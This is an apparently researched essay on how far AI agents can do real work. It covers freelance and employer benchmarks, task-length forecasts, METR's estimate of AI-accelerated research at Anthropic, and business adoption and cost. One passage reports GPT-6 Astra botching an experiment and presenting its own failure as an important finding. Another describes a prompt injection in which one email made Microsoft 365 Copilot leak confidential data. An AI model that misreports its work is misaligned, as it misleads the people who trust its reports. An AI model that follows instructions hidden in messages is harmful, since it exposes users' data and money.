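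More time and software weren't enough on their own, since Claude Opus 4.5 had both and scored only about 4%. In July, Opus 4.8 also worked with a critic but passed only about half as many projects as Fable 5. Customers can copy these conditions, so the higher rates show what an agent can deliver when someone sets it up well, but they don't isolate how much the models themselves improved.

The budgets also show that an agent isn't automatically cheap. If Fable 5 had spent its full $150 on all 240 projects, each of the 38 successes would have cost about $950, more than the average freelancer charged. It actually spent less, because the testers set the limit high enough that most projects wouldn't reach it. But an employer also pays for the failures, and someone still has to check the work.

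### Why AI judges gave scores that were too high

Human judges are expensive, so the testers tried to replace them with an AI. They adjusted the AI judge until its pass rate on older models matched the human judges' 3.3%. On two newer models, it passed more than twice as many projects as people did: 17.9% against 6.3% for GPT-5.5, and 18.8% against 8.3% for Opus 4.8. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so an AI judge can help show which model is better.

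The judge was too generous because checking this kind of work takes the same skills as doing it. For one project, GPT-5.5 had to redesign a bathroom and submit realistic pictures of the result. It submitted an attractive picture from an image generator, but its 3D model was malformed and had no surface textures. A judge would discover this only by inspecting the model in design software. For the same reason, a critic in the test can approve a worker agent's output that would not satisfy the client.

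### Which projects still fail

In October 2025, the judges found that 46% of the agents' work was of poor quality and 36% was incomplete. One agent delivered eight seconds of video instead of eight minutes. Corrupt or unusable files affected 18% of the work, and 15% had inconsistencies, such as a house that changed shape between two views. Some projects had more than one of these faults. The few successes included sound effects for a video game, logos, written reports and interactive charts.

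By July the faults were subtler. Fable 5's design for an engagement ring looked good at first glance, but the prongs that held the stone were crude. Neither its floor plan nor its animated advertisement for a tree-care company was good enough for a client. The models still could not transcribe music or try out a fast-moving video game. All of these tasks require an agent to look or listen closely, notice what is wrong and fix it.

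Agents' success rates depended little on how long a project took a person. In July, the rates were flat or rose slightly as projects got longer, whereas METR's method assumes that they fall. The Center for AI Safety therefore doesn't calculate time horizons for this test. METR's trend may still hold for software, but a design studio can't use a forecast that agents will manage month-long coding tasks in 2028 to predict when they will manage a two-hour drawing.

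The index covers a narrower range of work than its name suggests. Its projects come from 23 of Upwork's 64 categories, with a heavy emphasis on design, video and audio. It excludes work that involves talking to a client, working in a team or waiting months for a result. So 41.3% is not an estimate of how much of an accounts department an agent could replace. Language models can handle ledgers more easily than 3D models, but accounting also involves colleagues, suppliers and years of history.

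### Epoch's test on its own work

Epoch AI, which published Brand and Burnham's review, has tested whether AI could replace its own employees (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Six models attempted 11 realistic tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, data center research and experiment planning. Each model got its own workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee would, and had one attempt with no human help.

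The graders checked each task against a list of requirements that spelled out the standards Epoch applies to its staff. In October 2026, the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong and colleagues stress that this does not mean AI can do 65% of the work. Epoch would have rejected every result or sent it back for changes.

In a trial experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was studying too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. An employee who trusted the report would have published something false. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style, but it put so much information into a chart that readers would have struggled to understand it. Both models did better on coding and data analysis, where the instructions were clearer.

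*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reports on six models, including the two newest from Anthropic and OpenAI. None met the employee standard.

That result will probably stay negative even after agents become useful to Epoch, because of how the group chooses its tasks. It dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If it keeps removing tasks that AI has learned to do, only tasks that AI can't do yet will remain. With only 11 tasks from one small employer, the test also can't show how common such work is elsewhere. Its main value is that the people grading the work knew exactly what they needed from it.

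### How both results can be true

Fable 5.2 can satisfy many freelance clients and still fail to meet Epoch's standard, because the two tests count different things.

| Test | What the agent gets | What counts as success | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | A prepared office task with the relevant files | An expert rates the work at least as good as a professional's | 74%, February 2026 |
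| Remote Labor Index | A freelancer's brief and files | A reasonable client would accept the work | 41.3%, November 2026 |
| Epoch Automation Reports | A new employee's background information | The work meets every requirement for Epoch's staff | 65% of requirements on average, October 2026; no model met the full standard, November 2026 |

The Remote Labor Index counts each project that passes, even if the agent fails the next one. Epoch, by contrast, wants to know whether it could hand over a task and rely on the result. A freelancer who satisfied 41% of clients would earn some money, but an employer would not keep an employee with that success rate.

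It is also much easier to meet most of a task's requirements than all of them. Suppose a task has ten requirements and an agent has a 65% chance of meeting each one. If the chances are independent, it meets all ten only about 1% of the time. At 95% each, it meets all ten about 60% of the time. Real mistakes tend to cluster, so the true figures would differ, but the example shows how a model's average score could rise for years with little practical effect and then matter a great deal within a few months. Epoch's researchers expect a similar pattern, with people handing over each task once AI reaches the required quality.

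The amount of context a task requires also matters. A freelancer doesn't know the company, so the brief has to contain nearly everything. Epoch's staff already know what their readers find confusing and what a sound experiment looks like. A business choosing what to automate first could start with work it already sends to outside contractors. That work comes with written instructions and a clear point at which someone accepts it, so an agent is more likely to manage it than work that stays with a long-serving employee.

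None of the three tests shows when agents will cross the employee threshold. In February 2026, Epoch's Anson Ho tried to automate his own job with AI, but it failed all the tasks. He forecast that AI would be able to do at least some of them by the end of the decade.

### Task lengths inside OpenAI and Google

Naam argues that forecasters should use data from everyday work inside AI companies instead of extrapolating from tests. He draws on figures that OpenAI published about its researchers and on Google's model card, or technical summary, for Gemini 4 Argon. He converts each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests, into a time horizon. At 80% reliability, these horizons are 33 times longer than what OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times longer than what Google found.

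Naam's conversion gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best model available on September 1, 2026. He says this is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply that agents reached 80% reliability only on tasks of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

OpenAI's other results look better. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported that agents completed, without help, 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of finished models. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on November 18, calls this uneven pattern a "jagged frontier". In a September post with the same main title, OpenAI (2026) announced an automated "research intern" for well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled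 researcher a few days. These results are compatible because an agent may finish some three-day tasks while failing one in five 15-minute tasks.

### Whether Naam's comparison is fair

The gap between tests and real work is almost certainly large, but Naam's bigger ratios exaggerate it. METR never measured the 26.7 hours, which was converted from another score. METR's last solid 80% horizon was 3.1 hours, for Claude Mythos Preview in April. If that doubled every 3.6 months, it would have reached about 8 hours by September, or 40 times OpenAI's 12 minutes. The ratio of 33 is also fairer than 133 because it compares results for the same model.

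The 80% threshold causes another problem, which Naam lists among the objections to his argument. Some real tasks may be impossible, perhaps because a file is missing or the idea can't work. Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 8 hours and an 80% horizon of 2 hours, and 15% of its tasks then become impossible, whatever their length. To succeed on 80% of all tasks, it now has to succeed on 94% of the possible ones, which it can do only if they take 30 minutes or less. Its 80% horizon has fallen by three-quarters, although the agent is as able as before. Its 50% horizon falls much less, to about 5.6 hours. If 20% of tasks were impossible, it would have no 80% horizon.

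OpenAI's figures fit this explanation. If they describe the same set of tasks, a standard curve matches both 46% success at about three hours and 80% success at 12 minutes when about 15% of tasks are impossible. The 80% horizon on the remaining tasks would then be about 50 minutes, and Naam's 33-fold gap would shrink to about eightfold. Two data points can't prove that this is the cause. Agents might instead fail many short tasks because they lack background knowledge, and an employer would have to count those as real failures.

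METR and OpenAI may also measure human time differently. METR times people who are new to a project, while OpenAI's researchers already know their code. A task that counts as three hours for METR might count as one hour at OpenAI, which would make OpenAI's agents look worse even if their ability were the same.

Another possible objection is that Anthropic's agents are better, but their lead in freelance work would explain a twofold gap, not one of eightfold or more. On the Remote Labor Index, which tests agents on freelance work, Fable 5.2's score is about twice that of its nearest rivals. This supports the objection a little, but in October OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 shared first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

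Even if Naam is right about the level, agents could do long tasks before the end of 2033. An 80% horizon of 12 minutes in September 2026 would have to double about 9.7 times to reach a working month of 167 hours. If each doubling takes 3.6 months, that happens in August 2029, more than a year and a half later than METR's trend suggests. If each takes seven months, it happens in about May 2032.

Naam's claim about growth matters more for such dates. He finds that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend or *AI 2027* would predict. If each doubling took a year, agents wouldn't reach month-long tasks until 2036. But four months is a short time, and OpenAI's researchers were giving agents more complex work as the year went on. If the two-hour tasks of October were harder than those of June, the horizon would have grown more slowly than the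 agents' ability. A longer record of similar tasks would settle much of this dispute, and Naam wants Anthropic to publish the same kind of data.

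## Is AI speeding up AI research?

Anyone who extrapolates task lengths assumes that researchers will keep improving AI at about the same rate as before. If AI now does a growing share of that research, progress accelerates and the past trend underestimates it. This question affects AGI forecasts more than any other. Suppose a forecaster expects AGI in December 2036, after ten more years of progress at the old rate. If progress is twice as fast, the date becomes December 2031. If the pace doubles again after the first two years, the date becomes mid-2030.

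### How the loop works

Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which better AI speeds up work on the next model. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought splits the loop into three links. A more capable model supplies more research labor. The added labor raises total research effort, unless a shortage of computing power for experiments holds it back. The added effort then produces an even more capable model.

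The loop doesn't have to get faster each time round, because researchers make the easy discoveries first. Suppose an improvement multiplies research speed by *g*, and the next improvement of the same size takes *c* times as much research. Then:

time for the next improvement = time for the last one × *c*/*g*

If an improvement doubles research speed and the next one takes 1.5 times as much work, the next one arrives in three-quarters of the time the first one took. If it takes three times as much work, it takes 50% longer than the first. Without extra computing power, the loop sustains itself only while research speed grows by a larger factor than the work needed for each new improvement.

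AI can speed up research a great deal without meeting that condition. A company might double its pace once and then stay there, or slow down again as discoveries get harder. Evidence that AI has sped up research therefore does not by itself show that progress will keep accelerating.

### What METR found at Anthropic

The best evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5. METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, with the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. They had scores for unreleased models but did not use those models.

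METR estimates that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks is now twice as fast as it was between March 2024 and October 2025, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast plausible. Most of the team, but not all, agreed with this estimate.

The public part of the evidence is Anthropic's score on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025 the score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the same scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of them fit the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Either the tests had understated Anthropic's earlier models, or Anthropic tunes its models to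 tests less than its rivals do.

METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration behind the current pace. But it thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025, though it was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speedup came from AI.

Outsiders can't check the 80% figure because Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential information, redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that this made the work harder to check, but said the details could show other companies how to go faster. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, calls the report "commissioned by Anthropic" and points out that the company was about to sell shares to the public. METR took no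 payment but used Anthropic's models for free. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work.

METR's figure is close to Anthropic's own. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR calculated from numbers in the private version of the same document that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Because the two organizations used much of the same data, their agreement adds less evidence than a second independent study would.

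### How much of the research Claude leads

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

AI judges can give ratings that are too high, as one did on the Remote Labor Index. If Claude's ratings have a similar bias, 26% is too high. The steep rise since February could still be real if the bias stayed about the same.

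Even an accurate figure would show who does the work, not how fast it advances. Narayanan objects that handing tasks to AI is several steps away from faster progress. He notes that the highest level on Anthropic's chart, which seems to mean full autonomy on a task, was still at 0%. He expects people to keep the work that falls between tasks, such as deciding what a surprising result means for the next experiment, because nobody can describe it clearly enough to hand over. He also warns that if all researchers consult the same few models, their ideas may become more alike, and the field could discover less even if each person produces more.

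Counting lines of code has the same problem. Anthropic's engineers each contributed eight times as many lines a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in the company's earlier baseline period, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot study published on November 30, compares the results people achieved with two AI models. METR randomly gave participants either Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, or the newer Claude Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same program, which fine-tunes a model (gives it extra training for a particular purpose). People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people using Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speedup of 1.8x.

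This is the gain from using one model instead of another, so the gain over working without AI could be larger. If Opus 4.6 made people 1.5 times as fast on this task as they would be without AI, Fable 5 would make them about 2.7 times as fast. But a program's running time is easy to measure, and the participants didn't have to decide whether it was worth improving. The result is evidence that uplift is growing rapidly on well-defined work, but we can't infer from it how much sooner Anthropic will finish its next model.

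### From uplift to an Automated Coder

The AI Futures Project's simple method from August 2026 turns such speedups into a date. With Kokotajlo's values, the excess over 1x has to grow from 1 to 19, doubling every five months:

log₂(19 / 1) ≈ 4.25 doublings

4.25 × 5 months ≈ 21 months

Uplift would reach 3x in January 2027, 5x in June, 9x in November and 17x in April 2028, then pass 20x in May.

The doubling time is the weakest of the three numbers. In Anthropic's staff surveys, estimated uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. The excess over 1x grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. The forecasters lengthened that doubling time to about three and a half months because Claude Mythos Preview had been an unusually large jump. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly deferring to colleagues who thought growth was slower.

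| Doubling time of the excess | Basis | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | Staff surveys, uncorrected | Spring 2027 |
| 3.5 months | Staff surveys, corrected for Mythos Preview | November 2027 |
| 5 months | Kokotajlo's estimate | May 2028 |
| 10 months | Half Kokotajlo's pace, for illustration | Early 2030 |

The surveys are weak evidence on their own. When Anthropic used a staff survey in its February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) criticized the small sample, the framing and the coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". Measured effects can also differ greatly from survey answers. An early 2025 trial by METR found that AI slowed experienced programmers by 20% (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026, *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*). Exaggeration that grew as staff became more enthusiastic would matter more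 than a constant exaggeration, because it would make the doubling time look too short.

### Why the forecast moved to 2027

The full AI Futures Model simulates many possible futures. In each one, AI takes over more of the coding and gets better at "research taste", the judgment about which experiments to run. Both increase research output, which combines with growing computing power to produce better models. The simulations differ in their assumptions, such as how quickly research taste improves.

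METR's report let the forecasters check those simulations against data. If the overall pace has roughly doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has multiplied the pace by about 1.7. Lifland and colleagues calculated that this speedup was five months ahead of the story in *AI 2027*, though in August they had judged real progress to be slower than in the story. They then estimated in several ways when a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive.

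| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Full model, keeping only the simulations that match METR's estimate | February 2027; later if AI had sped progress up by only 1.2x in May 2026 |
| Research taste keeps improving at its recent pace, with no further acceleration | July or September 2027 |
| Uplift rises faster and faster for each point gained on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
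| Anthropic's automation levels keep rising as they have | Late 2027 |
| Uplift reported by staff keeps growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |

The agreement between these dates looks stronger than it is. Most of the methods use Anthropic's staff reports, its automation chart or METR's study of the company, so one misleading year at Anthropic could make all their dates too early.

Discarding the simulations that don't match METR's estimate also treats that estimate as certain. When a measurement disagrees strongly with a model, either could be wrong. Suppose a study like METR's would produce such a figure 80% of the time if the figure were true, and 10% of the time if AI's contribution were much smaller. If the figure had a 4% chance of being right before the study, roughly the most that any version of the model allowed in August, it would have a 25% chance afterward. The 80% and 10% rates are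 invented, and the forecasters also had good reasons to doubt their model. But the example shows why surprising evidence, most of it redacted, should move a forecast only part of the way toward the new estimate.

Ryan Greenblatt was also surprised, having expected a speedup of only 1.15x to 1.3x in 2026, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Mowshowitz was not surprised, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months that AI was speeding up their work.

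### Faster researchers and faster progress

In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff estimated, on average, that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. METR found that progress was only about twice as fast. Both could be true, because staff can work much faster without progress speeding up by the same amount.

Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, explains that a model's ability depends on better methods and more computing power for training. If each normally contributes half of the progress and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve three times as fast as usual for overall progress to double in speed. If methods normally contribute two-thirds, they must improve two and a half times as fast.

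Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labor and experiments matter equally, so that research output is proportional to the square root of the product of labor and computing power. If computing power stays the same, labor must then become nine times as productive for methods to improve three times as fast. Allowing for uncertainty, she gets a range of four to nine times. She raises this to about ten times because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner.

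If that is right, AI has already greatly changed research at Anthropic, and Cotra thinks the gain could compound very quickly. In April, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* had called even a fourfold speedup of this kind very unlikely.

Cotra notes that her tenfold estimate closely matches the twelvefold figure from the staff polls. The match is weak support, because her answer depends heavily on the assumed importance of labor. A threefold improvement in methods would require labor to be only about five times as productive if labor counted for 70% of research output instead of half, and about 39 times as productive if it counted for 30%. Staff answered the polls by clicking emoji in a chat channel, and METR gave the results very little weight.

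A Superhuman AI Researcher needs research taste as well as speed. The AI Futures Project reported in August that, in preliminary tests by P-Zero Research, Claude Opus 5 matched human experts in research taste on problems with checkable answers. But METR's staff did not find the evaluations that models designed for them useful, and designing evaluations is ordinary research work at METR.

### Whether experiments will hold research back

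Suppose a team spends two weeks preparing an experiment and two weeks waiting for the training run. If AI cuts the preparation to a day, the cycle falls from 28 days to 15. A company made up of such teams would have roughly doubled its pace, which matches METR's estimate, but it could gain almost nothing more, because eliminating the last day of preparation would only shorten the cycle to 14 days.

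Real teams can work around this by running small experiments side by side, or by using better judgment to skip the ones that would have failed. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to leave some ideas untested because each took a day or two to program, and that they now try far more of them. But the additional experiments have to share the same computers.

Davidson thinks that a doubled pace rules out the strongest claims that computing power limits research, since progress sped up without a matching increase in computing power. He still finds it plausible that the limit will appear later. Some methods may also show their value only in very large training runs, so extra labor would not find them sooner. METR found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year, according to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, but Anthropic redacted the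 analysis of possible obstacles. In a revised version of his essay, Davidson added that the shorter dates hold "if we take the METR report at face value".

### Whether something else caused the acceleration

The blogger nostalgebraist raises the most serious challenge to the 80% figure. In 2024, OpenAI began using large-scale reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length before answering. Its scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index then started to rise about twice as fast. Nobody credited AI agents with that speedup, because agents were still too weak to help much. Anthropic's scores also began to rise about twice as fast, but not until late 2025.

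After METR's report, a post in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* suggested that the acceleration might be the same improvement reaching a second company later. If AI agents had caused a further acceleration, the best models overall should now be improving about four times as fast as before 2024, but each company seems to have sped up just once.

The steady pace since then also fits this explanation. If AI were the cause, progress should have accelerated gradually as the models improved. For METR's account to hold, AI's contribution must have grown about as fast as the other causes faded. A year of noisy scores isn't enough to rule that out. METR also saw evidence on this point that nostalgebraist could not, but one Anthropic researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest reason for the speedup.

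A better-supported part of METR's case is that the faster pace has lasted. Mowshowitz notes that including Anthropic's newer internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7x to 1.9x and makes it hard to attribute the company's progress to one large jump with Mythos Preview, as the public models alone could suggest. But if Anthropic's progress was unusually slow before late 2025, the later pace would look faster by comparison.

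Even if nostalgebraist is right, a Superhuman AI Researcher could arrive in 2027, because the forecast based on research taste depends only on the recent pace continuing, whatever its cause. Davidson adds that anyone who doubts AI's role should conclude that ordinary research effort produces more progress than expected, which also makes a self-sustaining loop more likely. The cause matters more for what happens next, because a new training method speeds up a company's progress once, and that progress may slow again when the method matures, while better AI researchers should speed it up further with each model. Anthropic's scores in 2027 should help distinguish the two explanations if the tests are still hard enough to show the difference.

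## How fast do companies hand work to agents?

Faster AI research won't change an insurer's claims department until the insurer gives agents some claims to handle. About a quarter of US firms now use AI for any purpose, and official statistics suggest that far fewer have handed over a whole process.

### How many firms use AI

The US Census Bureau publishes a survey of businesses every two weeks, using a rotating sample of 1.2 million. Willison (2026) explains in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* that the wording of its AI question matters a great deal. Until November 2025 the Bureau asked whether a firm had used AI in the last two weeks in "producing goods or services", so a builder who used it only to draft letters could fairly answer no. It then asked about use in "any of its business functions". The Minneapolis Fed (2026) found that the new question gave a rate of 20%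 in early 2026, double the rate from the old question. Most of the rise in a chart that joins the two series therefore comes from the change in wording. In October the Bureau replaced "AI" with "Super Intelligence" to comply with an executive order.

On the broader question, the share rose from 17.3% in early November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. It was 25% by November 1, under the newest wording. Firms with at least 250 employees averaged about 41%. In May, the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) put finance and insurance at 34% and retail at about 14%.

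Other surveys put the share of firms using AI anywhere from a fifth to more than two-thirds. Eurostat, the EU's statistics agency, counts firms that use AI "to conduct their business" (The Sofia Globe, *Eurostat*), and the ONS, the UK's statistics office, counts those that use at least one AI technology. Statistics Canada's *Analysis on artificial intelligence use by businesses in Canada* (2026) still uses the narrower wording about goods and services. The highest figures come from the New York Fed's *Businesses Are Using AI to Transform Work, Not Cut Jobs* (2026), which covers one region, and *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries.

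| Survey | Which firms and what use | Date | Share using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Census Bureau, via Kent Applied | All employers outside farming; any function, last two weeks | Early October 2026 | 24.6% |
| Eurostat, via The Sofia Globe | 10 or more employees; to conduct business | 2025 | 20% |
| ONS | 10 or more employees; at least one AI technology | June 2026 | 35% |
| Statistics Canada | All employers; goods or services, last 12 months | April to May 2026 | 19.2% |
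| New York Fed | Service firms in and around New York; business processes, last six months | August 2026 | 61% |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Firms in the US, UK, Germany and Australia, as reported by executives | Published February 2026 | 69% |

Much of the spread comes from firm size. Most American firms are tiny, and a count of firms gives a café with three staff the same weight as a bank. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, found that 18% of US firms used AI last winter, or 32% when weighted by employment. Executives also count any use in the company, and employees often use AI without their employer counting it. In Britain, 55% of workers told the ONS that they used AI for work or education, while 35% of businesses reported using it.

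### Using AI and relying on it

Most of this use is shallow. Only 10% of the British firms that use AI told the ONS they use it extensively. At the typical New York service firm with AI, 17% of workers use it. The executives in the four-country survey used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten reported no effect on jobs or productivity over three years.

Bonney and colleagues found that 57% of US firms using AI last winter used it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. Two-thirds of all firms using AI used it only to help people with tasks. So at most a third, or about 6% of all US firms, used it to replace tasks, and most of those replaced only a few.

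None of these statistics agencies reports how many firms let an agent run a process from start to finish. The closest figure is from Canada, where 13.7% of firms using AI had AI systems that make decisions, up from 5.7% a year earlier. That is a rise from 0.7% to 2.6% of all Canadian businesses. The category could include older software, such as credit scoring, so the share with agents may be lower.

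Private surveys ask about agents, but the answers depend heavily on who is asked. Of nearly 2,000 people surveyed by the consultancy McKinsey in mid-2025, 23% worked for organizations that were expanding their use of an agent system somewhere, and another 39% worked for organizations that were experimenting with agents. No more than 10% reported expanding their use of agents in any single function. *Canadian firms slow to employ AI agents, survey shows* (Hemmadi, 2026) reports that 44% of executives at large and growing Canadian business-software companies said in May 2026 that their firms had adopted agents. Spicy Advisory, a consultancy, puts the figure at about 7% among British firms that use AI. Software companies can adopt agents unusually easily, so the British figure is the better guide to ordinary employers.

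The Anthropic Economic Index measures delegation by classifying what people ask Claude to do. Anthropic (2026) counts a conversation as automated when Claude gets a whole task, such as translating a document, with little or no further input. In September 2025 Anthropic's *Economic Index* first examined the API, which companies use to build Claude into their own software. About 77% of that traffic was automated, according to Particle.news' *Anthropic Index Finds Enterprise AI Skewing Toward Automation, Intensifying Jobs Policy Debate*. In its next report Anthropic found that automation still dominated API traffic, while just over half of conversations on its chat website were collaborative.

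The 77% is a share of the tasks companies send to Claude through their own software, not of all their work. A program that sends Claude 10,000 customer emails a day to sort by topic produces 10,000 automated tasks, even if people write every reply. Firms that connect their software to a model have also already decided to automate something.

In the June 2026 index, people who wrote a blog post with Claude in a chat typically went back and forth 13 times, while those who used the agent Claude Code typically gave it one instruction. Across all kinds of work, people left more decisions to Claude Code even when both products used the same model. Firms could therefore delegate more as they switch from chatbots to agents, even if the models don't improve.

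### How errors add up over a long process

An agent that gets 99% of steps right sounds reliable. But if a process has 50 steps and one wrong step spoils the result, the agent finishes without error only about 61% of the time:

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61

An agent that gets each step right 99.9% of the time completes a 50-step task about 95% of the time. If its accuracy per step falls to 95%, it completes the task only about 8% of the time. These figures assume that mistakes are independent and that nobody corrects them.

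Checks and retries raise the success rate a lot. Suppose software checks every step, catches nine errors in ten and makes the agent try again. Uncaught errors then fall from one step in 100 to about one in 1,000, and the success rate for the whole process rises to about 95%. If the software catches only half of the errors, the rate is 78%.

The position of the checks also affects how much work the agent repeats. With one perfect check at the end, the agent starts again after any mistake and works through 83 steps on average to finish a 50-step case. With a check after every ten steps, it repeats only the ten steps containing the mistake and needs about 55. But some steps, such as sending a payment, don't allow a second try, and retrying doesn't help if the agent misreads the same blurred order number every time.

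Checks also raise false alarms. If a check wrongly flags 1% of correct steps and sends each alarm to an employee, about four in ten cases will interrupt someone unnecessarily.

Because mistakes cluster in difficult cases, long processes are easier to automate than they would be if errors were spread evenly. Suppose each invoice takes 50 steps to process. The agent gets 99.9% of steps right on the 90% of invoices that are routine and 90% of steps right on the 10% that are odd, for an average of 98.9%. If the errors were spread evenly, 58% of the invoices would come out correct. In this example 86% do, because the odd ones almost always fail and the routine ones rarely do. A company that can recognize odd invoices in advance can send them straight to a clerk.

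### When an agent is worth its cost

A firm can compare what a person costs per case with what an agent would cost:

expected cost = agent's run + checking + (failure rate × cost of a person redoing the case)

In an illustrative example, a person handles a case for $40. An agent's run costs $3, checking the result costs $6, and the agent succeeds 80% of the time. Redoing the failed cases at $40 each adds an average of $8 per case, so the total is $17. If checking costs $25 instead, the total is $36.

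| Situation | Run | Checking | Redoing failures | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap checking | $3 | $6 | $8 | $17 |
| Expensive checking | $3 | $25 | $8 | $36 |
| Expensive checking, agent free | $0 | $25 | $8 | $33 |
| Expensive checking, 95% success | $3 | $25 | $2 | $30 |

When checking an agent's work is expensive, making the checking cheaper saves more than making the agent free or much better. The difference grows when the firm includes the cost of setting up the agent. If setup costs $200,000, a saving of $23 a case repays it after about 8,700 cases, while a saving of $4 a case takes 50,000, which a mid-sized firm might never reach.

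A firm could check only a sample of cases. If the firm that spends $25 per check looks at one case in ten, checking costs $2.50 a case on average, but 18% of cases then contain an undetected mistake. Sampling is cheaper only if such a mistake costs less than about $165, so it might suit lunch expense claims but not payroll tax. A firm that trusts a better agent can also check less, a saving the table doesn't show.

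Employees' time already limits how much work Anthropic can hand to agents. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August the company's agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. Even non-technical staff would need half of the working week to read everything their agents produced. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) attributes 80% of the delays in Claude sessions to agents waiting for a person. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) notes that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. An idle agent costs little, so the delay is a problem mainly when a customer is waiting too.

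Checking AI-written work can also fall to people who never agreed to do it. Huxiu's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026) recounts a study by Anthropic in which employees described "Claude grenades", where a heavy user sends the IT team seven pages of AI-written instructions. The recipients spend much longer on the instructions than the sender, who spends only seconds. The sender's department would record time saved even if the company as a whole lost time.

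### Old software, security, responsibility and reorganization

Many companies run their main processes on systems that are decades old, and replacing them is risky. When the British bank TSB moved its customer records to a new platform in April 2018, up to 1.9 million customers lost access to their accounts, and regulators later fined the bank £48.65 million. Agents can now operate programs from the screen, so a bank that wants to avoid a similar failure may prefer to keep its old system and have an agent click through it. This takes more steps than connecting the agent directly to a modern system, which gives it more chances to make mistakes.

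Security is a harder problem, because an agent that reads messages from strangers may follow instructions hidden in them. In June 2025 the security company Aim Security disclosed a flaw of this kind in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. A single email could make the assistant leak confidential data without the recipient clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said no customers had been affected. If an agent could also pay invoices, an attacker could use a similar flaw to steal money as well as data.

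Larger firms seem especially aware of the danger. In Canada, 30% of firms with at least 100 employees named cybersecurity or privacy as a barrier to using AI, compared with 13% of all firms. In New York, more than a third of the firms without AI had similar worries, and about half said AI didn't suit their kind of work. Cost was among their least common reasons, which is consistent with the cost test, where the AI itself is the smallest expense.

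Companies are also responsible for what their AI does. In February 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its chatbot misinformed him about fares, and rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. An insurer that lets an agent refuse claims should expect to answer for each refusal. It can limit the risk by letting the agent approve small claims and having an employee review every refusal, but it then saves less money.

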